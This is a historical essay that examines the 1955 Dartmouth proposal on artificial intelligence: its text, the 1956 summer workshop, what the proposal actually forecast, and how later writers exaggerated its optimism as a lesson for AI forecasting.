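# The 1955 Dartmouth Proposal as a Cautionary Case in AI Forecasting

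## The proposal and the summer of 1956

In August 1955, four American scientists, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, wrote a proposal asking the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of research at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire on what they called "artificial intelligence". According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, this is the first known use of the term. The workshop took place between June and August 1956, and many people date the start of AI as a field from it. Dartmouth marked the seventieth anniversary in October 2026 with a conference titled *What Must Remain Human?*, and the Foundation again paid part of the cost.

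Forecasters take an interest in the proposal because it gave a timeframe, one summer, for the progress its authors hoped to make. It has since become a stock example of overconfidence about AI. In a typical retelling, from the University of Sydney (2024), the scientists at Dartmouth were sure they could solve machine intelligence "in a single summer".

There are two ways to forecast when AI will reach a milestone. A forecaster taking the inside view works from the details and causes of the case itself, including what present systems can do, what holds them back, and how fast those obstacles are going away. A forecaster taking the outside view looks at how similar past cases, called the reference class, turned out. Suppose a laboratory announces that machines will do all of its research within two years. A forecaster using the outside view might gather similar earlier announcements, count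 how many came true on time, and start from that proportion. The result depends on which cases are in the class and whether the forecaster has described each one correctly. Forecasters often include the Dartmouth proposal in this class, so this section describes what it said and what happened next.

### The authors in 1955

McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth, came up with the idea of a summer study. His interest in intelligent machines dated from a 1948 symposium where the speakers compared the computer with the brain. In *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006), he recalled that his first ideas about such machines had left him unsatisfied, so he wrote his doctoral thesis on differential equations instead. In an earlier memoir, *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he traced the plan partly to a successful summer study on a defence topic at the RAND Corporation. He had heard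 of it and thought that several people working full time on AI for a summer "might make significant progress".

Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, was the most eminent of the four. He had founded information theory, the mathematics of sending messages reliably over noisy channels. He had proposed a chess program in 1950 and built a mechanical mouse that searched a maze for a goal. Minsky was a junior fellow in mathematics and neurology at Harvard. As an undergraduate he had helped build a simple learning machine modelled on nerve cells, and his doctoral thesis at Princeton was also about neural nets. Rochester managed information research at IBM in Poughkeepsie, New York. He and another engineer had shared responsibility for designing the IBM 701, a large computer then in wide use.

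McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon already knew one another's work. McCarthy and Minsky had spent the summer of 1952 in Shannon's group at Bell Labs, and McCarthy spent the summer of 1955 in Rochester's department at IBM, where he and Rochester recruited Minsky and Shannon to the plan. McCarthy and Shannon were also editing a collection of papers, *Automata Studies*, for which Shannon had wanted a modest title. McCarthy was disappointed by how few contributors wrote about making machines behave intelligently, and for the summer study he picked a name that would, as he put it, "nail the flag to the mast".

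### The text of the proposal

The typescript has 17 pages plus a title page. The first five pages contain the request, and the rest cover the authors' qualifications and research plans. The *AI Magazine* reprint (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 2006) left out the four statements in which each author wrote about his own work for the coming year.

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) begins by proposing "a 2 month, 10 man study". It bases the study on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The conjecture includes no date. The group would try to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves.

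In its next sentence, the proposal forecasts "a significant advance" on at least one of the four aims if the organisers choose the scientists carefully and the group works together for a summer. This summer forecast does not define a significant advance.

A list of seven "aspects of the artificial intelligence problem" follows:

1. Automatic computers. Present machines may be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but the main obstacle is that nobody can yet write programs that make full use of them.
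2. Programming a computer to use a language. Much of human thought may consist of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and conjecture, an idea that nobody had yet formulated precisely.
3. Neuron nets. How could one arrange a set of hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts? Several groups had partial results, and the authors wanted more theory.
4. Theory of the size of a calculation. Trying every possible answer in turn is inefficient, and measuring efficiency requires a theory of how complex different functions are.
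5. Self-improvement. A truly intelligent machine will probably improve itself, and some existing schemes for this deserve further study.
6. Abstractions. Someone should classify the types of abstraction and describe how a machine could form them from sensory and other data.
7. Randomness and creativity. Creative thinking may differ from merely competent thinking by a dose of randomness under the guidance of intuition.

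The Dartmouth proposal hedges several of these items. For example, it calls the idea about randomness "fairly attractive and yet clearly incomplete", and it says at the end of the item on language that nobody had worked out any examples.

The organisers planned the summer loosely and did not assign the group a common task. They would send the proposal to possible participants and ask who wanted to join and what each would like to work on. Members would circulate their earlier papers and ideas in the months beforehand. The group would hold regular seminars over the summer, leaving time for individual work and small informal groups.

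### What each author planned to do

Shannon proposed two topics and warned that personal considerations might keep him from staying the full two months. The first topic was how to compute reliably with unreliable parts, a problem similar to his earlier one of sending messages over a noisy channel. The second was a series of mathematical brain models, each paired with an environment for it to adapt to. He noted that discussions of mechanised intelligence often turn to the most advanced human activities, such as proving theorems, writing music or playing chess. He wanted to start instead with a simple and indifferent environment and work up by easy stages.

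Minsky argued that a machine that learns by trial and error makes painfully slow progress in a complicated environment unless it can form abstractions from what it senses. He said it also needs "motor abstractions", which relate its own actions to changes in the world. If the machine could pair the two kinds properly, it could predict the results of its actions and gradually build an abstract model of its surroundings. Given a problem, it would try out solutions in the model before acting, and its behaviour would look imaginative to an observer. Minsky's dissertation proposed a way of doing this, which he called "very tentative". By the summer of 1956 he hoped to have a model of the machine "fairly close to the stage of programming in a computer". This is the most concrete technical target with a date in the Dartmouth proposal. Hertog (2026), in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, misattributes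 the sentence to McCarthy.

Rochester, whose statement is the longest, wanted to know how a machine could show originality. Following the psychologist Kenneth Craik, he pictured thinking as the running of small engines in the brain that simulate the world and predict what an action will bring about. On a hard unsolved problem every reasonable action fails, so the thinker needs a hunch, and Rochester suspected that hunches involve randomness. But he did not think crude randomness would work. If a computer ran a random number as an instruction once in every 10,000 steps, he wrote, the result would probably be chaos until the machine tried something forbidden or hit a stop instruction. He thought it reasonable either to find out how the brain does it and copy that, or to take a class of real problems that demand originality and look for a program that solves them. He thought either approach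 would probably succeed eventually, but he could not tell which would be quicker, "nor how many years or generations it would take".

Until then, Rochester had mostly followed the brain-copying approach, simulating nets of neurons on IBM's computers. He reported that too little was known about how neurons relate to problem solving for the approach to work yet. He expected to finish a second set of experiments, already under way, and write a final report by the next summer. He planned to work on originality after that, but wrote that it was too early to predict what stage he would have reached by that summer.

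McCarthy proposed to study how language relates to intelligence. He did not believe that applying trial and error directly to sensing and moving would produce very complicated behaviour. He thought trial and error had to work at a higher level, where people form and test conjectures, seemingly by using language. English allows short arguments and guesswork, and it lets speakers refer to themselves and their own progress on a problem. The formal languages of the time lacked these properties. He hoped to construct an artificial language that had them and then use it to program a machine that could learn to play games well and do other tasks, but he set no date for either step.

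### The money

McCarthy first approached the Rockefeller Foundation early in 1955. In June he and Shannon met Robert Morison, the Foundation's director of biological and medical research, who was very unsure that it would fund such a visionary project. The authors submitted the proposal at the start of September.

The budget covered six salaries of $1,200 for academics without support from their own employers, two of $700 for graduate students, $2,400 for travel and rent, and smaller sums for a secretary, organisation, short-term visitors and contingencies. The stated total is $13,500, and the Rockefeller Archive Center gives the same figure for the request. The items add up to only $13,000, at least in the reset copy in circulation, so there is an error in either the original sum or the retyping. McCarthy gave the figure as $15,000 in 1987, apparently misremembering it, and Hertog gives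 $14,000.

Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks instead of two months. Warren Weaver, the Foundation's director of natural sciences and Shannon's co-author on a book about information theory, had given the proposal restrained support and left the decision to Morison. In a letter to McCarthy of 30 November 1955, Morison explained that his colleagues found "this new field of mathematical models for thought" challenging in the long run but hard to grasp clearly. He called the grant "a modest gamble" and reported much hesitancy about risking a large sum.

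### The summer

The best evidence for what followed is in the notes of two participants, Ray Solomonoff and Trenchard More. Solomonoff worked for a small research company in New York. Rochester was busy with a new computer, the IBM 704, and sent More in his place for three weeks. Grace Solomonoff drew on both sets of notes in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, which she warns is a "Ray's eye view" of the summer.

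On 26 May 1956 McCarthy sent Morison a list of eleven participants. Six would stay for the full period: McCarthy, Minsky, Ray Solomonoff, the engineer Julian Bigelow, Donald MacKay from London and John Holland from Michigan. Shannon, Rochester and Oliver Selfridge of MIT would come for four weeks, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon for the first two. McCarthy added that the group would concentrate on how to program a computer to form concepts and generalisations, though this could change once everybody had met.

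MacKay and Holland did not attend. Most of the others stayed for less time than planned, and several people who were not on the original list visited, some for a day or less. Ray Solomonoff listed twenty people as present, one of them unnamed. His notes date the workshop from about 18 June to 17 August, roughly eight weeks, although many accounts say it lasted six.

Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout, and even they missed sessions. Between three and about eight people attended each session that summer. Trenchard More took attendance for two weeks in July. For the whole week of 16 to 20 July, he recorded the same four people: himself, McCarthy, Solomonoff and a visitor named Tom Etter. He did not list Minsky that week. The following week, he counted five people on Monday, seven on Tuesday, four on Wednesday, five on Thursday and three on Friday.

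The participants had the top floor of the mathematics department to themselves and met on most weekdays in its main classroom, where one person led a discussion, usually about his own work. On 10 July Ray Solomonoff presented a scheme for machines that learn by induction from examples. The British researcher Ross Ashby came on 23 July to describe his homeostat, an electromechanical device that rewired itself until it was stable. The two note-takers recorded that it kept no memory of earlier solutions and that the time it needed grew exponentially with the number of its units. Newell and Simon came for a few days and presented a program that proved theorems in logic. In August Arthur Samuel of IBM talked about his checkers program, and his colleague Alex Bernstein talked about chess.

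McCarthy still wanted the group to work on something together. On 7 August he asked the others about working on chess, possibly using the IBM 704, and Ray Solomonoff wrote down their replies. Shannon was interested in chess but doubted that it had much to do with the AI problem. Selfridge did not think much of the idea but would go along with it. Samuel thought checkers would do as well, though he did not seem happy about how to get learning out of checkers either. Rochester preferred to have a machine solve problems from a probability textbook. He liked Minsky's ideas but found them too vague to start on, and he would accept chess if nothing better turned up. Minsky was "very much against chess" and wanted more interest in his own plan for a machine that would use drawn figures to do geometry. Bigelow would tolerate chess or any other approach, but was "not so optimistic" about how good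 thinking machines could be "in a few years". The discussion did not lead to a joint project.

Minsky explained the geometry machine on 13 August, Bigelow spoke two days later, and Ray Solomonoff gave the last talk on 17 August. McCarthy hoped several participants would speak at an engineering symposium in September, but he missed a deadline and gave a summary of the summer himself. He also drew up a mailing list of 47 participants, visitors and other interested people, and told them they would receive the project's report. McCarthy later acknowledged that nobody wrote one, although the participants had exchanged many documents. In November he sent Morison a copy of Solomonoff's paper on induction, and Morison replied that the Foundation was "naturally pleased" to see some of the summer's thoughts worked out so fully.

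## What the proposal predicted and whether it failed

The opening paragraph of the proposal contains a conjecture, an aim and a forecast, and different evidence would count against each. Retellings like the University of Sydney's combine them into one failed prediction.

### Conjecture, aim and forecast

McCarthy and colleagues put no date on their conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, so nothing that happened in the summer of 1956 could refute it. A good argument that some feature defies precise description would count against it, and decades of failure by capable people would weaken it without disproving it. Almost all of the difficulty lies in the description. McCarthy and colleagues wrote that if a machine can do a job, someone can program a computer to simulate that machine, so they considered simulation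 the easy half. McCarthy never gave up the conjecture. In a set of slides, McCarthy (2004) wrote that there is "nothing humans can do that humans can't make computers do", again without a date.

The proposal's aim was to look for ways to give machines language, abstraction, human problem-solving and self-improvement. This was a statement of intent, so it would be false only if nobody tried. The participants did try, though unevenly. Ray Solomonoff studied how a machine could improve itself by learning from examples, Minsky worked on problem solving, and Selfridge talked about how a machine might tell which sentences are close to a question.

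The proposal forecast "a significant advance" if a well-chosen group worked together for a summer. The forecast would be refuted only if such a group did so and made no such advance on any of the four aims. *AI prediction case study 1* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2013) classifies the proposal as a plan, meaning a conditional prediction that the plan will succeed if someone carries it out. The participants did not carry it out, since only three of them stayed throughout, so strictly speaking the workshop never tested the forecast. This is only a partial defence, because the proposers used the forecast to ask for money and were responsible for getting the group to work together. A reader in 1955 would have assumed they expected to manage it.

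### Results that began at the workshop

The proposal did not define "a significant advance." A lenient judge might accept any lasting result that began at the workshop, and there are several candidates.

Minsky's geometry machine is the easiest to trace. A program can search for a proof by breaking the theorem into smaller statements and breaking those down in turn, but the number of possibilities grows quickly. Many of the statements are false, and trying to prove them wastes time. Minsky wanted the program to draw a figure and drop any statement that was not true in it. If two angles were plainly unequal in the drawing, the program would not try to prove them equal. Nilsson's history *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010) quotes Minsky's recollection that he simulated the procedure on paper in about an hour. It produced a proof about isosceles triangles that was new to the participants,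 though they later learned it was well known. Rochester took the idea back to IBM and gave it to Herbert Gelernter, who had just finished a doctorate in physics. Gelernter started in September 1956, with McCarthy as a consultant, and had a working prover by 1959.

The same project led to the programming language Lisp, which became a standard tool of AI research. At the workshop, Newell and Simon described storing formulas as lists. Lists suit data of varying size, such as a sum, which can be stored as a plus sign followed by any number of terms. McCarthy liked the lists but disliked Newell and Simon's language for handling them, and he thought of adding list operations to Fortran, IBM's new language for scientific calculation. Gelernter and a colleague, Carl Gerberich, did this for the geometry prover. In 1958 McCarthy wanted to write a differentiation program. The derivative of a sum is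 the sum of the derivatives, so the natural program calls itself on each term, which Fortran did not allow. As he recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he concluded he needed a new language, and work on Lisp began that autumn.

McCarthy also traced alpha-beta pruning, a standard method in game-playing programs, to the summer of 1956. The first chess programs examined every reply to each move under consideration. After hearing Alex Bernstein describe his chess program, McCarthy suggested that once a player sees that a move would lose the queen, the player normally need not consider the opponent's other replies. Bernstein was unconvinced. It is unclear who deserves the credit, because Samuel's checkers program and Newell and Simon's chess program also contained some form of the method. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote a long article about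 it but could not establish exactly who had done what.

Ray Solomonoff's work on induction may be the deepest result of the summer. According to Grace Solomonoff, he wrote 175 pages on it that summer. After a talk by McCarthy, he asked how one could extrapolate a long sequence of symbols that described events in the world. The next day, McCarthy asked him to suppose that they found a computer in an old house that had been printing exactly that sequence and was about to print the next symbol. Wouldn't they bet that the symbol would be correct? His point was that a program that reproduces the past data is a good guide to what comes next. Solomonoff later developed a general theory of prediction that gives more weight to theories with shorter codes, and it became a foundation of algorithmic information theory. Still, he wrote that the workshop "wasn't very suggestive" and that it had given him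 an idea of "how poor most thought in this field is".

The Logic Theorist was the most impressive program shown that summer, but it was not a result of the workshop, because Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw had done much of the work before they arrived. Simon worked through its first proof by hand on 15 December 1955, and in January he told a class that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine. The program went on to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous treatise on logic. Three people had therefore made a significant advance on one of the proposal's problems within about a year of its date. This showed that a small group could make that kind of advance, as the authors had supposed, although this group had a definite target and had started before the workshop.

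### Scoring the summer forecast

| What "a significant advance" might mean | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some lasting result that began at the workshop | Gelernter's prover (1959), Lisp (begun in 1958), Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction | Came true, mostly years later |
| A joint advance during the summer | Participants kept to their own projects | Failed |
| Machines that use language, form concepts and improve themselves | Nobody had built one by August 1956 | Did not happen, but the authors never forecast it for the summer |

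A joint advance is the reading closest to the proposal's wording, because the forecast was about a group working together. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy recalled that there was "no real joint work". People already working on AI mostly continued with their previous approaches, and people who mainly worked on other problems did not take up AI. Some of them did influence each other. Minsky later wrote that Ray Solomonoff's ideas about induction completely replaced his own older approach, which used neural nets, but the two did not produce a joint result. On this reading the forecast failed, and McCarthy agreed. In 2007 he said his belief that a lot of smart people could make substantial progress in a summer had turned out to be "very much over optimistic".

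Counting any lasting result as success makes the test too easy, since most gatherings of able researchers would pass it. McCarthy called the direct scientific result meagre, though "perhaps no more meager than that of many conferences". He thought the workshop's main importance was that it gave the field a name and a goal. In 1958 he and Minsky asked Jerome Wiesner, who ran an electronics laboratory at MIT, for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a keypunch for an AI project, and Wiesner also offered them six graduate students. Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, took notes on a talk in which McCarthy ranked the workshop's symbolic role above its specific results and said he had not expected this. Launching a field is a large consequence, but it is not progress on any of the four aims, so it does not make the forecast correct.

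The proposal predicted only an advance on at least one problem, not a solution, so retellings that have the authors promising intelligent machines by the end of the summer are wrong. The authors' individual plans were also modest. Even Minsky's, the most concrete, did not extend to a working program. The best evidence for a bolder prediction is McCarthy's 2006 remark about his "hope for a breakthrough towards human-level AI", meaning AI that can do about everything a human mind can do. He may well have hoped for such a breakthrough in 1955, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that people unconsciously edit their memories of their own predictions, and they recommend judging only what the forecaster wrote at the time. Even the breakthrough McCarthy described would have fallen short of human-level AI.

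### McCarthy's explanations

McCarthy gave different reasons for the shortfall at different times. In 1987 he blamed the timing, because the Foundation did not provide the money until December, when most people already had firm summer plans. In hindsight, he thought the organisers should have tried for 1957. He did not believe the group had spent all of the $7,500, so a larger grant on the same date might not have helped much.

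In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, written in October 2006, he said there were three reasons but gave only two. The Foundation had paid only half of what the organisers asked for. The main reason, he said, was that the participants had their own research agendas and "weren't much deflected from them", so they came at different times and stayed for different periods.

Three months earlier, at a fiftieth-anniversary conference at Dartmouth in July 2006, McCarthy had given a different main reason why the workshop fell short of his expectations, according to Nilsson: "AI is harder than we thought". Chao and Aggarwal heard him speak within days of that conference, and their notes mention the money and the separate agendas but not the difficulty. Difficulty may have been the reason he left out in October, but that is a guess.

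The lesson for forecasters depends on why the workshop fell short. If the money came late and busy people would not drop their own projects, the case is a warning about organising research. Many collaborations fail this way, so it would have little bearing on how well experts judge the difficulty of AI. If the workshop fell short because AI was harder than the founders thought, then experts misjudged the same thing AI forecasters have to judge today, and the case deserves some weight as a precedent.

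The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because McCarthy was explaining different things. In October he was explaining why the participants did not work collectively, which their separate agendas are enough to account for. In July he was talking about his hopes for a breakthrough, and AI was too difficult for better attendance to have produced one that summer. Gelernter had a job at IBM, a clear idea to start from and McCarthy's advice, yet he did not produce a program that proved theorems in school geometry until 1959. Eight weeks of perfect cooperation might have yielded another good theoretical idea like Solomonoff's, but hardly a machine that used language.

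### The conjecture and AI in 2026

Since the conjecture has no deadline, the relevant evidence is what machines can do now. The proposal's standard was that machines should act in "ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". Its four aims are a convenient test of this.

Machines can now use language, as the proposal aimed. *How did the 1955 plan for AI go?* (Petrovic, 2026) compared the proposal with the state of AI in September 2026 and concluded that language had advanced the most. Language models converse, write code and can take in up to a million tokens, or word fragments, at once. They work by predicting the next token from patterns in their training text. Nobody built the formal language with rules of conjecture that McCarthy had planned.

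The aim of solving "kinds of problems now reserved for humans" required solving only some of the problems reserved for humans in 1955. The Logic Theorist had begun to do this by 1956. Petrovic cites AI systems' gold-medal-level scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Those scores alone go far beyond the proposal's aim.

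The evidence on abstraction is more mixed. Models trained on text and code form abstractions that carry over from one exam, programming project or language to another. But Minsky also wanted machines to form abstractions from what they sense and do. In July 2026 Google DeepMind announced a model that turns visual input and verbal instructions into whole-body movements of a humanoid robot. Other researchers build "world models", which learn to predict how a scene will change, much as Minsky's imagined machine would. In May 2026 a team including the AI researcher Yann LeCun reported that such models succeeded about 50% of the time at pushing an object into place. Success fell to about 12% when the team changed the colour of the agent doing the pushing, and to about 6% when they changed the background colour. A machine with a good abstraction of pushing would ignore the background. These results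 apply only to the models the team tested, and they do not show that the missing abstraction is impossible to describe.

Whether machines improve themselves depends on how self-improvement is defined. Samuel's checkers program learned through training and eventually played better than he did, so machines have improved themselves in a modest sense for decades. A stricter definition requires a machine to design its own successor. According to Fortune (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that its model Claude was producing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of how much each new model improves, and according to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning* (2026), the company acknowledged that humans still drove model development.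 Favaro and Clark wrote that no system could yet develop its own successor fully autonomously.

These successes bear on the conjecture only if a trained network counts as a precise description of what it does. For much of their programme, the authors seem to have had in mind a description written by people, who would work out how a piece of thinking goes and write down the steps. McCarthy continued to see AI this way. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, he wrote that programs had plenty of speed and memory but could do only what their designers understood well enough to program. In a recorded talk, *John McCarthy: AI will be simple*, he imagined AI arriving after 200 years, along with a textbook on how to do it, in which the hardest part to write would be the explanation of why nobody had thought of it sooner.

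To make a trained network, people instead specify its general structure and a procedure for adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. A computer then runs the procedure on a very large set of examples, changing the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes down how to form a generalisation or understand a sentence.

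Trained neural networks arguably bear out the proposal's conjecture. A trained network is a finite list of numbers with rules for combining them, which is a description precise enough for a machine to run. The proposal did not require a person to write the description or even understand it, and it included neuron nets in its list of topics.

Petrovic disagrees, arguing that nobody has described what a network learns as precisely as the conjecture required. The objection has some merit, because a description of how to form abstractions should explain what forming an abstraction consists of. A network's weights specify one particular machine that can do it, mixed in with everything else that machine can do. Similarly, someone who copied a brain atom by atom would have a machine that thinks, but might understand thinking no better than before. Armstrong and colleagues, who judged the proposal's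 predictions "very wrong", made a related criticism before today's systems existed. They argued that the Dartmouth group had captured some of its informal understanding in formal models and wrongly concluded that it could capture all of it.

The favourable verdict fits the wording better. The conjecture is only that a precise enough description is possible in principle, and a network that uses language well shows that one exists for that ability. But the study was also meant to "proceed" on the basis of the conjecture, which did much less well as a working method. Researchers got machines to use language before anyone could describe how people do it. Since the conjecture covers every feature of intelligence, no list of successes can prove it, but it has far more support now than in 1955 and nobody has refuted it.

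### Programs or machine capacity

The authors also argued that the main obstacle was programming more than machine capacity, a claim that present systems help to test. Decades later, McCarthy still held in *Basic Questions* that "the computers of 30 years ago were fast enough" if people had known how to program them.

Not everyone in 1955 agreed. That year Willis Ware chaired a session on learning machines at a computer conference in Los Angeles. In his introduction, which Nilsson quotes, Ware wrote that computers would have to become many times faster, do many things at once and have memories several orders of magnitude larger. With those improvements, he expected machines to imitate considerable portions of the brain's activity "in the relatively near future". He was right that hardware mattered but too optimistic about the date.

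Rochester's IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory. Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone who expected to build AI on such a machine had to assume that most of the human brain's processing was wasted. They add that this assumption was neither obviously wrong nor obviously right in 1955. Progress on language and neural nets eventually came from large networks running on large computers. At 16 bits per weight, the 701 could have held 4,608 weights. A language model with ten billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs about two million times as much memory as the 701 had.

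The claim is more accurate as an account of what limited researchers at the time. In the summer of 1956, Fortran was not quite ready, hardly anyone had a way to handle lists, and the Logic Theorist soon showed what a new kind of program could do on an existing machine. The methods for training large networks are also programs that nobody knew how to write in 1955. McCarthy could still be proved right if someone found a program that used language well on a computer as small as the 701, but the programs found so far are far too large for such a machine.

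## How the proposal became an example of overoptimism

Writers who cite the proposal as a warning tend to quote its first paragraph, which contains the summer forecast, and leave out the more cautious pages that follow. They also tend to read it in light of much bolder predictions that Simon and Minsky made later.

### Citations in books on AI risk

In his chapter on AI in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the proposal's first paragraph and calls it "a genuine mistake" to have written that a significant advance "can be made" in a summer, instead of "might". He treats "can" as a specific guess about how hard the problem was and how long it would take, and more specific guesses are less likely to be right. He is lenient about the mistake, asking "How were they to know?", because the authors had no earlier experience to warn them.

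Yudkowsky does not mention that McCarthy and colleagues began the sentence with "We think that", though these words soften it only a little. His criticism is fair, but the choice of one verb is a much smaller fault than the one the proposal is famous for.

Yudkowsky cares more about safety. The authors hoped for machines that could use language, be creative and improve themselves, and he argues that anyone building such machines must also make them benevolent. He correctly notes that the authors did not raise this question, even to dismiss it. He does not use the proposal to argue that AI is far away. Earlier in the chapter, he responds to people who expect slow progress because of AI's reputation for it, using the example of an expert who was too pessimistic. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and nine years later Enrico Fermi's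 team started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction.

In the opening chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes the same paragraph as evidence of an "optimistic outlook" among the participants and calls the workshop a "brash beginning". He also writes that the pioneers of AI believed human-level AI was imminent, and Yudkowsky similarly writes that in the summer of 1956 it seemed "just around the corner". The proposal gives no date for human-level AI, so neither of them could have got this from it. Bostrom thinks the early errors show that the technical difficulties were greater than the pioneers foresaw, but he does not conclude that AI is impossible, and his view leaves open how great the difficulties are.

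Even a measured account can inflate the forecast slightly. *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, a Santa Fe Institute Press introduction to one of Minsky's papers, credits the workshop with setting AI apart from related fields. But it also says the workshop failed to produce "such dramatic advances", when the proposal had forecast "a significant advance" on at least one problem.

### The claim that funding dried up

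In Dartmouth's alumni magazine, Hertog wrote that when the workshop failed to deliver, people dismissed AI as a pipe dream and "research funding dried up". If so, the proposal would be a much stronger warning, because one overoptimistic forecast would have set back the whole field.

The evidence from the following years is against it. When McCarthy and Minsky asked Jerome Wiesner for an AI laboratory at MIT in 1958, he responded "enthusiastically rather than with a blank stare", as McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference*. McCarthy partly credited the workshop, which had drawn engineers' attention to the subject. He founded another AI project at Stanford in 1963. After McCarthy's move, Minsky announced in an MIT progress report "a major effort" to connect the group's work to a new computer that many people could use at once. He believed that only a shortage of qualified people and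 the limits of the machines were holding the field back. Later, in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at MIT, 1970-1971*, Minsky and Papert asked the US defence department's research agency to support work on machine vision, language and mathematics.

The agency must have been paying for AI research by then, because it later cut its spending, though an application alone does not prove that the money arrived. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, collected several accounts of when support fell. The US government cancelled its funding for machine translation after a critical report in 1966. Funding for neural networks shrank after 1969, when Minsky and Papert published a book proving that simple networks had serious limits. Around 1973 the defence agency reduced its AI funding, and a report by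 James Lighthill led the British government to end support at all but two universities. Nilsson, however, thought that promising applications kept overall funding up through the 1970s.

The first broad cuts to AI research came about seventeen years after the workshop. IBM was a partial exception. McCarthy recalled that the company stopped tolerating AI research in 1959, but he did not connect this with the workshop, and Gelernter's geometry prover worked that same year.

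Bostrom attributes the disappointment of the 1970s to the failure of early methods on larger problems. Suppose a program looks for a proof by trying every possible sequence of steps, with five options for each line. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible five-line proofs, which a computer can check one by one. But there are 5⁵⁰ possible fifty-line proofs, or about 9 × 10³⁴, which is too many for any computer. In 1955, McCarthy and colleagues had already listed the inefficiency of this kind of search as a problem.

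Hertog also quotes a 2006 interview in which Ray Solomonoff said McCarthy thought they would all "work together and get something really going". Solomonoff then burst out laughing, and Hertog takes him to be laughing at the absurdity of imagining AI as a reality. Solomonoff was more likely laughing at the idea of the group working together, which he had just mentioned and which never happened. He had spent the summer at Dartmouth on a theory of how machines could learn.

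### Bolder predictions after 1956

Simon, who did not help write the proposal, made some of the best-known early predictions. In a 1957 talk he said there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He added that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, and to write music that critics would find valuable. No computer beat the reigning chess champion in a match until 1997.

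In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". No such machines existed in 1980, but Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to list jobs where people would keep a comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. This context helps Simon less than Muehlhauser suggests, because comparative advantage depends on relative productivity. If machines were ten times as good as people at accounting and twice as good at digging, people would still have a comparative advantage in digging. Simon could therefore expect machines to be able to do every job and still expect people to keep some of them.

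Minsky co-wrote the proposal, so his predictions are better evidence of what its authors believed. In 1961 he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his listeners' lifetime. In 1967, twelve years after the proposal, he wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved. That prediction is far bolder than anything in the proposal.

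The most extreme prediction is probably not genuine. In 1970 Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and later said Darrach had made the quotation up. Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust the article, which was about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth. According to the historian Daniel Crevier, it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the laboratory was changing computers throughout Darrach's visits and never demonstrated anything for him.

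The denial does not clear Minsky of overoptimism, because he published the 1967 prediction himself. He later recalled agreeing with McCarthy's estimate of four to 400 years for an intelligent system. Muehlhauser found no record of either man giving such a range before 1977, when McCarthy told a reporter "five to 500 years".

Muehlhauser concludes that the hype between 1956 and about 1973 was real, but that people commonly exaggerate what the best-known predictions implied. Some forecasts from those years were cautious. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. He allowed that it might take anywhere from about 10 to 500 years. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when machines would reach adult human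 intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Two years earlier, Darrach had reported that "give us 15 years" was a common remark among Minsky's colleagues.

These later predictions do not establish what the proposal's authors believed in 1955. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded the Stanford project with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. If so, McCarthy was very optimistic by 1963, but by then he had seen programs prove theorems and learn checkers, which may well have raised his expectations.

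### The 2014 case study

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, wrote in a forum post, *In the beginning, Dartmouth created the AI and the hype*, that all he had known about the proposal at first was its "absurd optimism", and he quoted two sentences from its first paragraph as typical. Then he read the rest and was "impressed". He thought the authors were working on the right issues and had sensible plans for going further. He decided that the rational belief in 1955 would have been "AI is probably imminent", though even this goes beyond what the authors wrote.

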